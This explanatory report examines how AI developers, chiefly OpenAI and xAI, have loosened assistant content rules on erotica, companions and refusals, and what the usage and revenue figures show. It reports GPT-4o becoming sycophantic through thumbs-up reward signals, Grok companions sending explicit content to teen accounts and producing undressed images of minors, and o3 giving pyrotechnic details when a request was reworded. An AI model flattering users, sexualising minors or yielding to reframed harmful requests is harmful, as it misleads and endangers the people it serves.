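# Loosening the content rules of AI assistants to gain users and subscribers

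## What an assistant's content rules are and how they can be loosened

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best-known general assistants are ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Grok (from SpaceXSI, formerly xAI), Meta AI, Gemini (from Google) and Claude (from Anthropic). People use them for homework, code, medical concerns and love letters, and some want romance or sex from them. Each developer therefore has a content policy that sets out what its assistant may produce, for whom and in what setting.

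Since 2025, several developers have relaxed these rules or announced that they would. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, an opt-in setting that would allow erotic text conversations with adult users, but later shelved it. xAI and Meta introduced flirtatious characters. Developers also worked to make their assistants refuse fewer harmless requests.

A content policy is spread over several layers, some public and some not. A reply reaches the user only if it passes all of them.

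### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks for a scene in which two characters, both in their thirties, spend their first night together.

The first layer is the usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective November 20, 2026, bans sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and any sexualisation of people under 18. Nothing on the list covers erotica about consenting fictional adults. A user who asks for the night scene therefore breaks no rule, however explicit the request, unless he tries to bypass the safeguards, which the policy forbids. The policy binds the customer, while the other layers determine what the model writes back.

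The behaviour specification comes next. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. The version published on October 27, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override root rules, and only OpenAI can change system rules. Instructions from developers (here, the businesses that build on the model) rank below these, followed by instructions from users and then guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, a user who wants a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

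The rule on erotica is set at system level, so neither the user nor a business can lift it. It says the model should not generate erotica except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or similar contexts. OpenAI's worked example suggests that the artistic exception does not cover every short story. A user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex in a train. The approved reply keeps the tension but leaves out the explicit detail, and OpenAI marks the explicit version as a violation, though both are fiction. The model would therefore write the night scene up to roughly the point where the sex begins.

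OpenAI makes an exception when a user pastes in their own explicit draft and asks for better grammar. The model should help, provided it adds no explicit material. OpenAI reasons that a corrected copy poses little added danger when the user already has the text.

That version of the Spec is a year old, and OpenAI has revised it since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for August 18, 2026 list changes on teenagers, false premises and outdated guidance, along with a few small edits. They do not mention erotica, so the rule probably still stands.

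The developer then trains the model to behave as the specification describes, but the match is never exact. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can lag behind a revised document, can produce behaviour that nobody intended and can never cover every situation. A model asked for the night scene may therefore refuse to write a kiss. Declining a request that the developer's own policy allows is called over-refusal. The model may also go further than the rule permits.

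The system prompt is text that the company places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It can change an assistant's manner without new training. In January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated a system prompt to make the default personality of one ChatGPT model more conversational. A business can use its own instructions to tighten the rules, so that a homework tutor built on the same model declines all romance. OpenAI can also use a system message to relax a system-level rule, and it created that level partly so that rules could vary with the user's age. In principle, OpenAI could therefore permit the explicit version of the night scene for adults without changing the root rules.

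Filters are separate programs that check the user's message, the model's draft answer or both, and stop the exchange if they detect forbidden material. OpenAI mentions blocking specific requests and monitoring for unusual activity among the precautions outside the Spec. It also supplies written rules for outside developers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) lists graphic sexual content and romantic role-play among the topics covered by one set. A badly tuned filter can stop the night scene even when the model's draft is acceptable.

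The last layer is the account's age tier. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). CW Pakistan reported that these rule out immersive romantic role-play and first-person intimacy with teenagers, even inside a story. If the user asks ChatGPT to play one of the two lovers, a teenager's account should get a refusal, while an adult's account gets a scene. The tier can also set defaults elsewhere. OpenAI turns on safe search for teenagers in its Atlas browser, while some adults can choose whether to use it.

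The scene reaches the user only if every layer allows it. A developer can therefore rewrite its public policy without users noticing any difference, because a filter still blocks the material. It can also greatly change what users receive without editing the public policy.

### Three ways to loosen, and the limits that stay fixed

The most visible way to loosen the rules is to permit a kind of content they used to exclude. OpenAI planned to do this with ChatGPT's adult mode. It wrote in the Spec that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after the first edition of May 2024, and that it was exploring erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts. The launch was first due in December 2025 and had already been delayed twice by the time TechRadar published *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. Developers usually permit such content only for some users,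 so they have to find out who is an adult.

A developer can instead change a default, which alters the reply a user gets without asking for anything special but leaves the outer limit where it was. The refusal default is what the assistant declines when neither the user nor the business deploying it has changed any setting. The Spec's rule against gratuitous abuse is only a user-level default, so a user who asks for a roast should get one. If OpenAI demoted the rule to a guideline, a joking tone might be enough to prompt insults without a request.

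OpenAI says it prefers to put as many instructions as possible at that lowest level, to avoid being paternalistic. It also gives businesses broad latitude, reasoning that those with overly restrictive rules will be "less competitive in an open market". Developers can make a related change by reducing over-refusal, which leaves the rules as they are but gets the model to answer requests its policy already allowed.

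The remaining way is to add a companion persona, a character with a name and a personality, built for friendship, flirtation or romance with the user. This doesn't require changing the written rules. In its *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on October 27, SpaceXSI warns that the service may respond with "sexual situations" if users type suggestive or coarse language or choose certain features, and a flirtatious character is clearly such a feature.

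Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that rates media for families, tested Grok in January and found companions that engaged in uncensored erotic role-play. Even the companions made for teenagers became less safe over long conversations, to the point of answering teen accounts with explicit content. The app also sent push notifications that continued sexual scenarios. Someone who wants the night scene from an ordinary assistant has to ask for it, and the input filter can block the request or the model can refuse it. When the character opens the subject, there may be no request to catch, so any layer that checks the output has to catch the content instead.

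Every layer should block the night scene if its two characters turn out to be sixteen, whatever the user's age, settings or subscription. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarizes the February 2025 Model Spec and lists sexual content involving minors as the only entry in the "prohibited" class. The exception for editing a user's own text did not apply to it. Erotica was in a less restricted class, "sensitive" content, which the model could produce in some contexts.

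OpenAI bans sexualising minors on all its services. SpaceXSI (2026) does the same in its acceptable use policy, effective August 14, and both companies report suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Both also forbid sexual depictions of real people without their consent, and SpaceXSI specifically names "undressing or nudifying" them.

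An assistant can still produce content that a fixed rule bans. Common Sense Media's assessment of Grok cites an investigation that California's attorney general opened into xAI in January 2026 over undressed and sexual images of women and children. Nobody proposes lifting these bans to win subscribers. Developers have instead been loosening their rules on sex and romance between adults, where the adults are fictional or one of them is the user.

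### What ChatGPT and Grok allow

On that ground the two products differ a good deal.

| | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Erotic text | Romantic and "steamy" scenes without explicit detail. Explicit text only in artistic, scientific and similar contexts | No ban on erotica about fictional adults. Bans on sexualising children and on pornographic likenesses of persons |
| Romantic role-play | No ban for adults in the usage policy. Ruled out for ages 13 to 17 in immersive or first-person form | No general ban. Sexual situations may arise, depending on features, settings and prompts |
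| Companion personas | Users pick a style and tone and can adjust the warmth | Companion characters, some of which engaged in erotic role-play in tests of January 2026 |
| Documents | OpenAI: Model Spec, October 27, 2025; under-18 principles, December 18, 2025; release notes, January 22, 2026; usage policy effective November 20, 2026 | SpaceXSI: acceptable use policy, August 14, 2026; consumer terms, October 27, 2026. Common Sense Media: January 2026 |

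The Grok column is based largely on what SpaceXSI has left out of its rules. Grok does not have to write erotica just because no rule bans it, and a filter or system prompt may still block a given scene.

The rules also vary by country and platform. SpaceXSI sets a general minimum age of 13, requires a parent's permission for users aged 13 to 17, and promises minors the safeguards that "applicable law" requires. In Australia, it may withhold adult content until it has determined that a user is 18 or over. Its Australian terms also ban material depicting "abhorrent or offensive" fantasy practices, with incest as the example. People who use Grok inside the social network X are subject to X's terms instead.

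### General assistants and companion apps

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, whose product is conversation with a character, offered chatbot romance before the general assistants did. Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* described millions of people already turning to chatbots for affection, and presented adult mode as one of the industry's biggest companies entering an existing market.

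Grok blurs the line between general assistants and companion apps. SpaceXSI's App Store listing for it advertises research, coding help and image generation but doesn't mention companions. In a review on the same page, one user writes that he installed the app only to try Ani, one of its characters, and warns that she is "for adults". He also liked that she could look things up for him, so for this one user the app was both a companion and a general assistant.

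The same rule change matters more in a general assistant, mainly because it reaches more people. OpenAI describes its models as interacting with hundreds of millions of users. If an age check or filter fails for one user in a thousand, that affects 300,000 people in an assistant with 300 million users, compared with 3,000 in an app with three million.

People who install a companion app want a companion, but most people, including teenagers doing homework, use a general assistant for other things. A changed default also applies to them, whether they wanted it or not. Other businesses build on OpenAI's models, so a change in a model's behavior can also affect products that OpenAI does not run.

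People who choose a companion app may well spend more time with its characters and grow more attached to them, so the risk to each user could be higher than in a general assistant. An opt-in setting inside a general assistant would also leave most of its users unaffected. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether the developer loosens the rules by permission, by default or by character. But a large user base can increase revenue as well as harm. If a new feature persuades one user in a thousand to subscribe, a product with 300 million users gains 300,000 subscribers.

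## How looser rules could raise use and revenue, and what the figures show

A month's subscription revenue is the product of three numbers:

revenue = active users × share who pay × price

SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026, disclosed Grok's user and subscriber numbers when it filed to list its shares. About 117 million people use Grok each month, and about 1.9 million of them, or 1.6%, pay for a SuperGrok plan, Social Media Today reported from the filing. At $30 a month, the price of the standard plan in 2025, those subscribers would bring in $57 million a month before app-store fees. The actual figure could be higher or lower, because some subscribers are on a cheaper "Lite" plan and others on a "Heavy" plan that cost $300 a month at launch.

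Most subscribers carry over from one month to the next:

next month's subscribers = this month's subscribers × (1 − churn) + new subscribers

Churn is the share of subscribers who cancel each month. Suppose, for illustration, that Grok's churn is 5%. It would then lose 95,000 of its 1.9 million subscribers in a month and need 95,000 new ones to keep the total steady. If churn fell to 4% and sign-ups stayed the same, the total would grow by about 184,000 in the first year and gradually approach 2.375 million, the level at which 4% is again 95,000.

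A jump in sales at launch is weak evidence of a feature's lasting value. If a new feature brings in 100,000 people in one month and 5% of them leave each month, about 54,000 are left a year later. If they came for the novelty and 30% leave each month, about 1,400 are left.

Neither formula includes time spent. A subscriber who chats for four hours a day pays the same as one who asks two questions a week, and costs more to serve. Long conversations earn money only if they keep subscribers from cancelling, lead free users to subscribe, or give the developer something to sell to advertisers. Developers still track time closely. Elon Musk, for example, pressed xAI to measure "user active seconds", according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*.

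### Which number each kind of loosening moves

Permitting erotica would raise the share of users who pay if the developer reserved it for subscribers, and would lower churn if people stayed for it. Replika, a companion app, began charging for erotic messages while it still ran on OpenAI's models. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that distraught users then wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. That need gave them a strong reason to pay, but it also worried OpenAI's policy staff. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content.

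Changing a default, such as making the tone warmer or refusing fewer requests, mainly affects the number of active users and how many users leave. The change reaches everyone at once, so a small effect per person can matter more overall than a feature that is popular with the few people who switch it on.

Companion personas can bring in new subscribers immediately, since xAI at first offered its characters only to people on the $30 plan. If users grow attached, fewer should cancel later. Attachment also makes a product hard to change. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reported that some users grieved when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, in February 2026. One wrote that people would come to see the decision as a crime.

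Looser rules also carry costs that the formulas leave out, and the largest on record is legal. SpaceX reserved over $500 million for potential litigation losses, at least partly over sexualised images from Grok, according to *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's log of AI incidents. The reserve is larger than the 2025 growth in combined revenue from X and Grok subscriptions, which Social Media Today reported as $365 million. Looser rules might have contributed to that growth.

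Looser rules can also drive away advertisers. X earned $4.4 billion from advertising in 2022. In 2025 xAI, by then its owner, reported total revenue of $3.2 billion. It's unclear how much of the difference is due to content, but $57 million a month in subscriptions is $684 million a year, less than a sixth of X's 2022 advertising revenue.

Apple and Google can refuse to carry an app, which would stop most new subscriptions on phones. Governments can also restrict it. After several countries imposed bans and restrictions over images of undressed people, xAI limited Grok's image features, according to Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead*.

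The effect of looser rules on business customers is harder to predict. A bank can set stricter rules for its own product, so its customers need not be exposed to what the developer allows consumers. But the bank may still prefer a supplier that isn't in the news for pornography. That risk matters most for a developer that sells heavily to businesses.

### What happened when ChatGPT became more flattering

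The best evidence that an assistant's manner affects use comes from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries conducted for The New York Times. OpenAI began to measure its audience in early 2023 by hiring a firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why use should matter. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

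That month OpenAI's engineers prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model. They built many versions, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups and compare the results. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and those given it were more likely to return daily, according to four employees.

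HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model. The team thought something was off because HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway on April 25.

Users noticed right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI had decided to restore the previous version, from late March.

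OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the technical cause. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had not loosened any written rule. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy throughout, but the model moved away from the spec because of what users rewarded.

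The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said that no hands-on tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some said the model "felt" slightly off. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against good A/B results and followed the results. OpenAI later described this as "the wrong call" and promised to block launches over a model's behaviour even when the numbers look good.

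An A/B test is a strong design because the groups differ only in the version they receive. But HH also brought changes to memory and fresher data, so flattery may not be the only reason for the higher return rate. OpenAI's post says only that users liked the model and that such tests look at usage patterns. The claim about daily returns therefore comes only from the four employees, and their account does not give the size of the increase.

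People who return to an assistant more often do not necessarily pay for it. After HH, OpenAI restored the March version as the default, which was also one of the updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called "too sycophant-y and annoying". The extra use had no visible effect on app-store sales that summer, though sales should have risen if flattery sold subscriptions quickly. Ariel (2025), in *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer*, a post for the app-data firm Appfigures, estimates that growth in ChatGPT's mobile revenue was flat in June and that revenue fell by 8% between June and August. School holidays may explain some of this, and the estimates leave out anyone who subscribes on the web.

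In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore relax its restrictions. Customers could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it. OpenAI had already said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default can suit 500 million people a week. Letting users choose a personality allows the company to offer warmth to those who miss it without irritating the rest.

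Also in October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of it from four people with access to the company's Slack. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

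If the paying share and the price stay the same, 5% more users means 5% more subscription revenue. The real gain would probably be smaller, since users a company has to win back are less likely to pay than those who come on their own.

The evidence that OpenAI's October announcements were meant to help reach the 5% target is stronger for tone than for erotica. OpenAI's managers saw that a cooler model had lost them goodwill, set a target for daily use and restored the warmth, although the company's joint study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users. The article doesn't report that the memo mentioned erotica, and OpenAI had been considering a "grown-up mode" well before the announcements.

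### What the companions added to Grok's sales

xAI released the Grok 4 model on July 9, 2025 and its first companion characters on July 14. Appfigures estimated the Grok app's daily takings on Apple's iOS before and after both launches, and ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Hits Wild Revenue Spike with “Waifu” Companion* (2025) reported the numbers. The downloads for July 14 in the table follow from the reported rise of 40% to 171,000 the next day.

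| Day in July 2025 | Event | Revenue before Apple's fee | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Day before Grok 4 | $99,000 | 52,000 |
| 11 | Two days after Grok 4 | $419,000 | 197,000 |
| 14 | Companions launch | $310,000 | about 122,000 |
| 15 | Day after the companions | $337,000 | 171,000 |

Grok 4 more than quadrupled daily revenue. The companion characters raised downloads by 40% but revenue by only 9%, or $27,000, equal to 900 monthly subscriptions at $30. Revenue rose by about $2.20 for each extra download after Grok 4, but by only about 55 cents after the companions. Judging by these figures, many people came to look at the characters but few paid.

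The comparison is rougher than it appears. xAI introduced its $300 plan, the most expensive from any major chatbot company, along with Grok 4, according to MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns*. About 1,100 buyers of that plan would account for the whole $320,000 rise between July 8 and July 11, so the effect attributed to the new model could come from a small number of enthusiasts with money to spend.

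The companions may also have raised revenue by more than 9%. Revenue had been falling by roughly 10% a day since July 11. At that rate, it would have been about $280,000 on July 15, so the companions would have added $57,000 instead of $27,000. Some people probably bought the plan for the companions on July 14, the baseline day, which would make the increase look smaller. But Grok was in the headlines that week for antisemitic replies in which it called itself "MechaHitler", and some of the new users may have come out of curiosity about that.

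The figures for these four days make it unlikely that the companions caused an immediate jump in iOS sales as large as the one that followed Grok 4. Even the generous estimate of $57,000 is less than a fifth of that earlier rise. But four days of data cannot show whether subscribers who came for a character stayed longer than others. A monthly subscription bought on July 15 renews in mid-August, so any effect of attachment on cancellations would appear only then.

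The monthly estimates cover a slightly longer period. Grok's mobile revenue after store fees was $2.8 million in March 2025 and $3 million in May, according to Ariel, in *Grok Gives and Grok Takes*. It then rose 161% in two months, from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August. If the stores kept 30%, customers paid about $313,000 a day in August, close to the iOS takings on the day the companions launched. The two figures are only roughly comparable because August includes Android, but revenue did not fall back to its June level after the launches.

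It is impossible to tell from monthly totals which launch kept Grok's revenue up. By the end of August xAI had also released Imagine, which makes images and videos, and Musk was promoting all of it on X. Ariel credits the new features and the promotion together. Rivals grew over the same two months with features unrelated to romance. Gemini's revenue rose by 55%, helped by the video model Veo, and Claude's rose by 40%, helped by the programming tool Claude Code. Grok grew faster, but from a small base.

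Some of Grok's earlier growth had also come from revenue that used to go to X, which has the same owner. Until February 2025, people who wanted Grok paid for it through X. Once Grok had its own app and subscriptions, revenue moved there, and X's mobile revenue fell from $18.8 million in April to $16.7 million in May.

### How much of Grok's use is sexual, and who pays

By 2026 the stronger claims were about use. In June, The Information reported that two xAI employees estimated that pornographic images and videos, adult role-play and other sexual activity drove "well over half" of Grok's traffic (quoted by the technology blogger Gruber, 2026). It added that many of the most popular posts on forums for Grok users were pornographic. Herald Business, a Korean newspaper, describes both sources as former employees. It also relays that even Grok's coding model received a significant share of requests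 for pornographic or nude imagery, apparently because that model costs less, and that some staff objected to how much the business depended on adult content.

Two people's estimate is weak evidence, even if both were well placed to know. "Traffic" is undefined in the passage and could mean requests, time or computing load. More than half of the traffic could also come from fewer than half of the users. If a fifth of users each sent six times as many requests as each of the others, they would account for 60% of all requests. The estimate combines images, video and text, so it doesn't show how many people use Grok for erotic conversation, which is what OpenAI planned to offer.

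In 2025, OpenAI published a finding, based on a sample of conversations, that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to it, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. The percentage is much smaller than Grok's "well over half", but it is a share of users rather than traffic, and it excludes anyone who role-plays without becoming attached.

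Part of the gap also comes from who chooses each product. People who want pornography go where the rules allow it, so Grok's traffic overstates how often the average ChatGPT user would ask for it under the same rules, while ChatGPT's traffic understates this because ChatGPT refuses such requests. In data that Kantrowitz published from Apptopia, a firm that measures app use, 82% of Grok's weekly users were male, compared with half of ChatGPT's. Sexual content isn't the only possible reason for that difference, since 77.8% of Claude's users were also male.

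Grok's audience grew while its rules were loose. Its share of Americans who use a chatbot app on a given day rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% in January 2026, and the last three percentage points of that rise came within a month. Daily downloads went from about 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January, just as news broke that Grok would undress people, including minors, in photographs on request.

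That surge is poor evidence of demand for erotica depicting consenting adults. Grok's current rules forbid what it was producing then, no competitor could lawfully copy it, and the scandal brought the app publicity. Monthly downloads had also fallen to 8.3 million by April, after xAI restricted the feature. That was nearly 60% below their January peak, according to figures from the data firm AppMagic cited by Republic World.

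Use also fell in the United States, where Grok had 28.2% fewer daily users in July than in April, according to Apptopia's data brief *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). Because casual users left, a larger share of the remaining audience, 57%, used the app often. But the time each user spent in Grok fell by 13.5% from July to August, while it rose by 6.8% across the other leading chatbots, according to a later Apptopia brief.

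Few of these people paid. Recon Analytics, a research firm, surveyed 260,000 Americans and found that 0.174% paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026, which would be about 450 respondents. Grok's record up to then is good evidence that permissive rules and notoriety can attract many visitors to an app, but much weaker evidence that they attract paying users. Gruber conceded that pornography might be a sustainable business, but doubted that SpaceX's investors thought they were investing in it.

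### When one developer's loosening puts pressure on the rest

A developer may loosen its rules even if it expects little profit from doing so, because it fears losing customers to a rival that has already loosened its own. A small example shows when that fear is justified.

Suppose developers A and B each earn 100 a month under strict rules. Loosening the rules costs a developer 6 through lawsuits, lost business customers and wary advertisers. If only one loosens its rules, it takes 10 from the other and earns 2 from people who had paid neither developer. If both do, customers have no reason to switch, and the developers share the 2 from new customers. Each cell of the table lists A's earnings first.

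| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| A stays strict | 100, 100 | 90, 106 |
| A loosens | 106, 90 | 95, 95 |

A earns more by loosening whether B is strict (106 instead of 100) or loose (95 instead of 90). B faces the same choice, so both loosen and earn 95 each, though each would have earned 100 if both had stayed strict.

The outcome depends on how many customers switch. Suppose a developer that loosens alone takes only 3 from its rival. Once B has loosened, A earns 97 by staying strict but only 95 by loosening too. Loosening first would also lose money, since it brings in 3 + 2 and costs 6.

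Let *s* be the revenue that switches to a looser rival, *n* the new revenue from people who paid neither developer, and *c* the cost of loosening. A strict developer with a loose rival earns 100 − *s*. If it also loosens its rules, it earns 100 + *n*/2 − *c*, which is more when *c* is less than *s* + *n*/2. Once both have loosened, they are worse off than at the start if *c* is greater than *n*/2. They therefore fall into the trap when *c* is between *n*/2 and *s* + *n*/2, as in the table, where *c* is 6 and the limits are 1 and 11.

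If the new revenue *n* is large, both developers gain from loosening because they are meeting a demand that nobody had met. If it is 20 instead of 2, for example, each earns 104 when both loosen. Costs can also differ between companies. With only 3 of revenue switching and 2 of new revenue, a developer whose cost is 2 earns 103 by loosening alone, while its rival falls to 97 but has no reason to follow. The permissive developer then has a niche that the others can leave to it.

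xAI looked like such a developer in 2025, with a small audience and much to gain from attention. The litigation reserve suggests that its costs were higher than it had reckoned with. Users harmed by an assistant bear a further cost, which enters a developer's calculation only if a court, a regulator or its own conscience puts it there.

Nobody outside the companies knows *s*, but Apptopia's figures suggest that it is modest. In the second quarter of 2026, 86% of Americans who used chatbot apps opened only one of them at least five times in a month, Apptopia's threshold for real use. Apptopia also compared people's use in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a second app. In three of the four pairings, users kept the new app and spent more time in the old one. In the fourth, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. Apptopia suggests that they may have used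 Claude for more intensive projects, which has little to do with looser rules. It did not test ChatGPT users who downloaded Grok, the pairing that would best show whether permissive rules draw people away.

ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to Apptopia data in Fortune (2026). Grok gained more percentage points than Gemini over the same period. But the whole market was growing, so a developer could lose share without losing customers if new users chose its competitors.

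Competition from Google has alarmed OpenAI. On December 1, 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "Code Red" and prioritised improving ChatGPT over other projects, including advertising (Fortune, 2025). Gemini's monthly users had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, after Google released a popular image generator. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*, the improvements Altman wanted included personalisation and the ability to "answer a wider range of questions". He may have meant fewer refusals, or just a more capable model.

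The example with A and B does not cover this kind of pressure. A developer that loses users to a rival with a better model may loosen its rules, even if the rival has not, because that is quicker than building a better model. But allowing erotica is unlikely to win back people who left for better code or pictures.

Kantrowitz expects the stock market to add to the pressure, because companies that report to investors every quarter will find it harder to hold back romantic chatbots if that means missing earnings forecasts. Looser rules bring in users within days, while lawsuits take years, so impatient shareholders would give the legal costs less weight than the gains. But going public also leads companies to disclose such costs, as SpaceX did when it reported its litigation reserve in its filing.

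ChatGPT's recent record gives OpenAI little reason to copy Grok. In June 2026, ChatGPT's share of daily American users rose for the first time in eleven months, even though it had no adult mode. It still lost 1.7% of its daily users that month, and its share rose only because its competitors did worse. Grok's share fell from 10.6% to 8.7%.

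## Fewer refusals by default

Adult mode never reached ChatGPT's users, but OpenAI has worked for years to make ChatGPT refuse fewer requests. This loosening affects everyone who uses an assistant, and most of it is unrelated to sex.

### How a developer sets the default

A model learns from examples when to refuse. A labeller, who may be a person or another model, reads a request with one or more possible replies and marks the reply that best fits the company's rules. Training then makes similar replies more likely. OpenAI intended the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024) as a guide for the researchers and labellers who prepare such examples. To change when a model refuses by default, a company can revise the guide, label new examples and retrain the model.

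The model may learn a cruder rule than the one intended. If nearly every example containing the word "kill" ends in a refusal, the model may also refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process. Models also make the opposite error, answering requests they should refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI asked the company's o3 model how to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. When the request read like an engineering exercise, o3 supplied the figures. When it began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen", o3 apologised and refused, although both versions asked for the same information. Its training had centred on the user's apparent intent, which it could judge only from the wording.

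A filter instead gives each request a score, say from 0 for harmless to 1 for dangerous, and blocks any request that scores at or above a threshold the developer chooses. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 borderline requests reach a filter, of which 9,500 are harmless and 500 would lead to a harmful answer.

| | Strict filter (blocks from 0.3) | Loose filter (blocks from 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
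| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 1,900 (20%) | 380 (4%) |
| Harmful answers let through | 50 (10%) | 200 (40%) |
| All refusals | 2,350 | 680 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 81% | 56% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 helps 1,520 more people with harmless requests but lets through 150 more harmful answers, a ratio of roughly ten to one. That trade is worth making if the harmful answers are crude jokes but not if they are usable instructions for a weapon, so a developer has reason to set a different threshold for each subject. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both wrongful refusals and harmful answers, which requires a filter that is better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones.

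Even with the loose filter, most refusals in the example are wrong because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. A user who complains about a refusal is therefore usually right about their request, but that doesn't mean the threshold is wrong.

### What the Model Spec has said about sensitive content

The May 2024 draft covered erotica with a rule: "The assistant should not serve content that's Not Safe For Work (NSFW)". OpenAI defined this as anything out of place in a professional conversation, which could include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. The draft distinguished rules from defaults, and neither users nor businesses could override a rule. The main exception was that the model should never refuse to translate, summarise or otherwise transform text that users supplied.

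OpenAI's comment on the rule attracted more notice than the rule itself. The Hindu reported that the company was considering whether it could responsibly let people produce NSFW material in age-appropriate settings. The next day a spokesperson told Quartz that OpenAI had "no intention to create AI-generated pornography", though it thought conversations about sexuality were worth exploring carefully.

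In February 2025 OpenAI replaced its single NSFW rule with three classes of content: "prohibited", "restricted" and "sensitive". It classed erotica and gore as sensitive, so the model could produce them in some contexts. In its comment, OpenAI now said it was exploring "how to let developers and users generate erotica and gore", according to a passage that a user quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?* Nine months earlier, the company had been asking whether to allow this. It still ruled out sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

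*Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's announcement, barely mentioned any of this. It presented the revision as a defence of intellectual freedom, under which "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" unless the model would cause significant harm. Its examples were political and cultural questions, which the model should answer without pushing an agenda. OpenAI also said that one section of the new Spec covered every reason it intended its models to have for refusing, so any other refusal was a mistake by the company's own standard.

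Users probably noticed the change less than the headlines suggested. Kowatek's *ChatGPT can now write erotica as OpenAI eases up on AI paternalism*, a repost of a news article, described a universal policy that "potentially" gave users more flexibility. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, the example of the steamy train story still has the model leave out the explicit detail.

That same week OpenAI removed the warnings that told ChatGPT users when content might break its terms. According to Bangladesh Pratidin's *OpenAI removes warning messages in ChatGPT* (2025), Laurentia Romaniuk, who worked on model behaviour there, said the aim was to cut "gratuitous/unexplainable denials", and Nick Turley added that people should be able to use ChatGPT as they saw fit, within the law and without harming themselves or others. The removal made ChatGPT feel less censored, but OpenAI told TechCrunch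 that it was purely cosmetic and did not affect what the model wrote, a statement repeated in Kowatek's *OpenAI tries to ‘uncensor’ ChatGPT*.

A technical revision in September 2025 mattered more for erotica. Until then, OpenAI's platform rules and its system messages had the same authority. According to the company's release notes, it renamed the platform level "root" and placed it above the system level. By October, the rule on erotica was at the system level, where OpenAI could still relax it for adults.

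OpenAI tightened other parts of the Spec over the same months. In October 2025 it extended the guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. It also added a root-level section that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. No one can override a root rule, so the section would have applied in an adult mode too.

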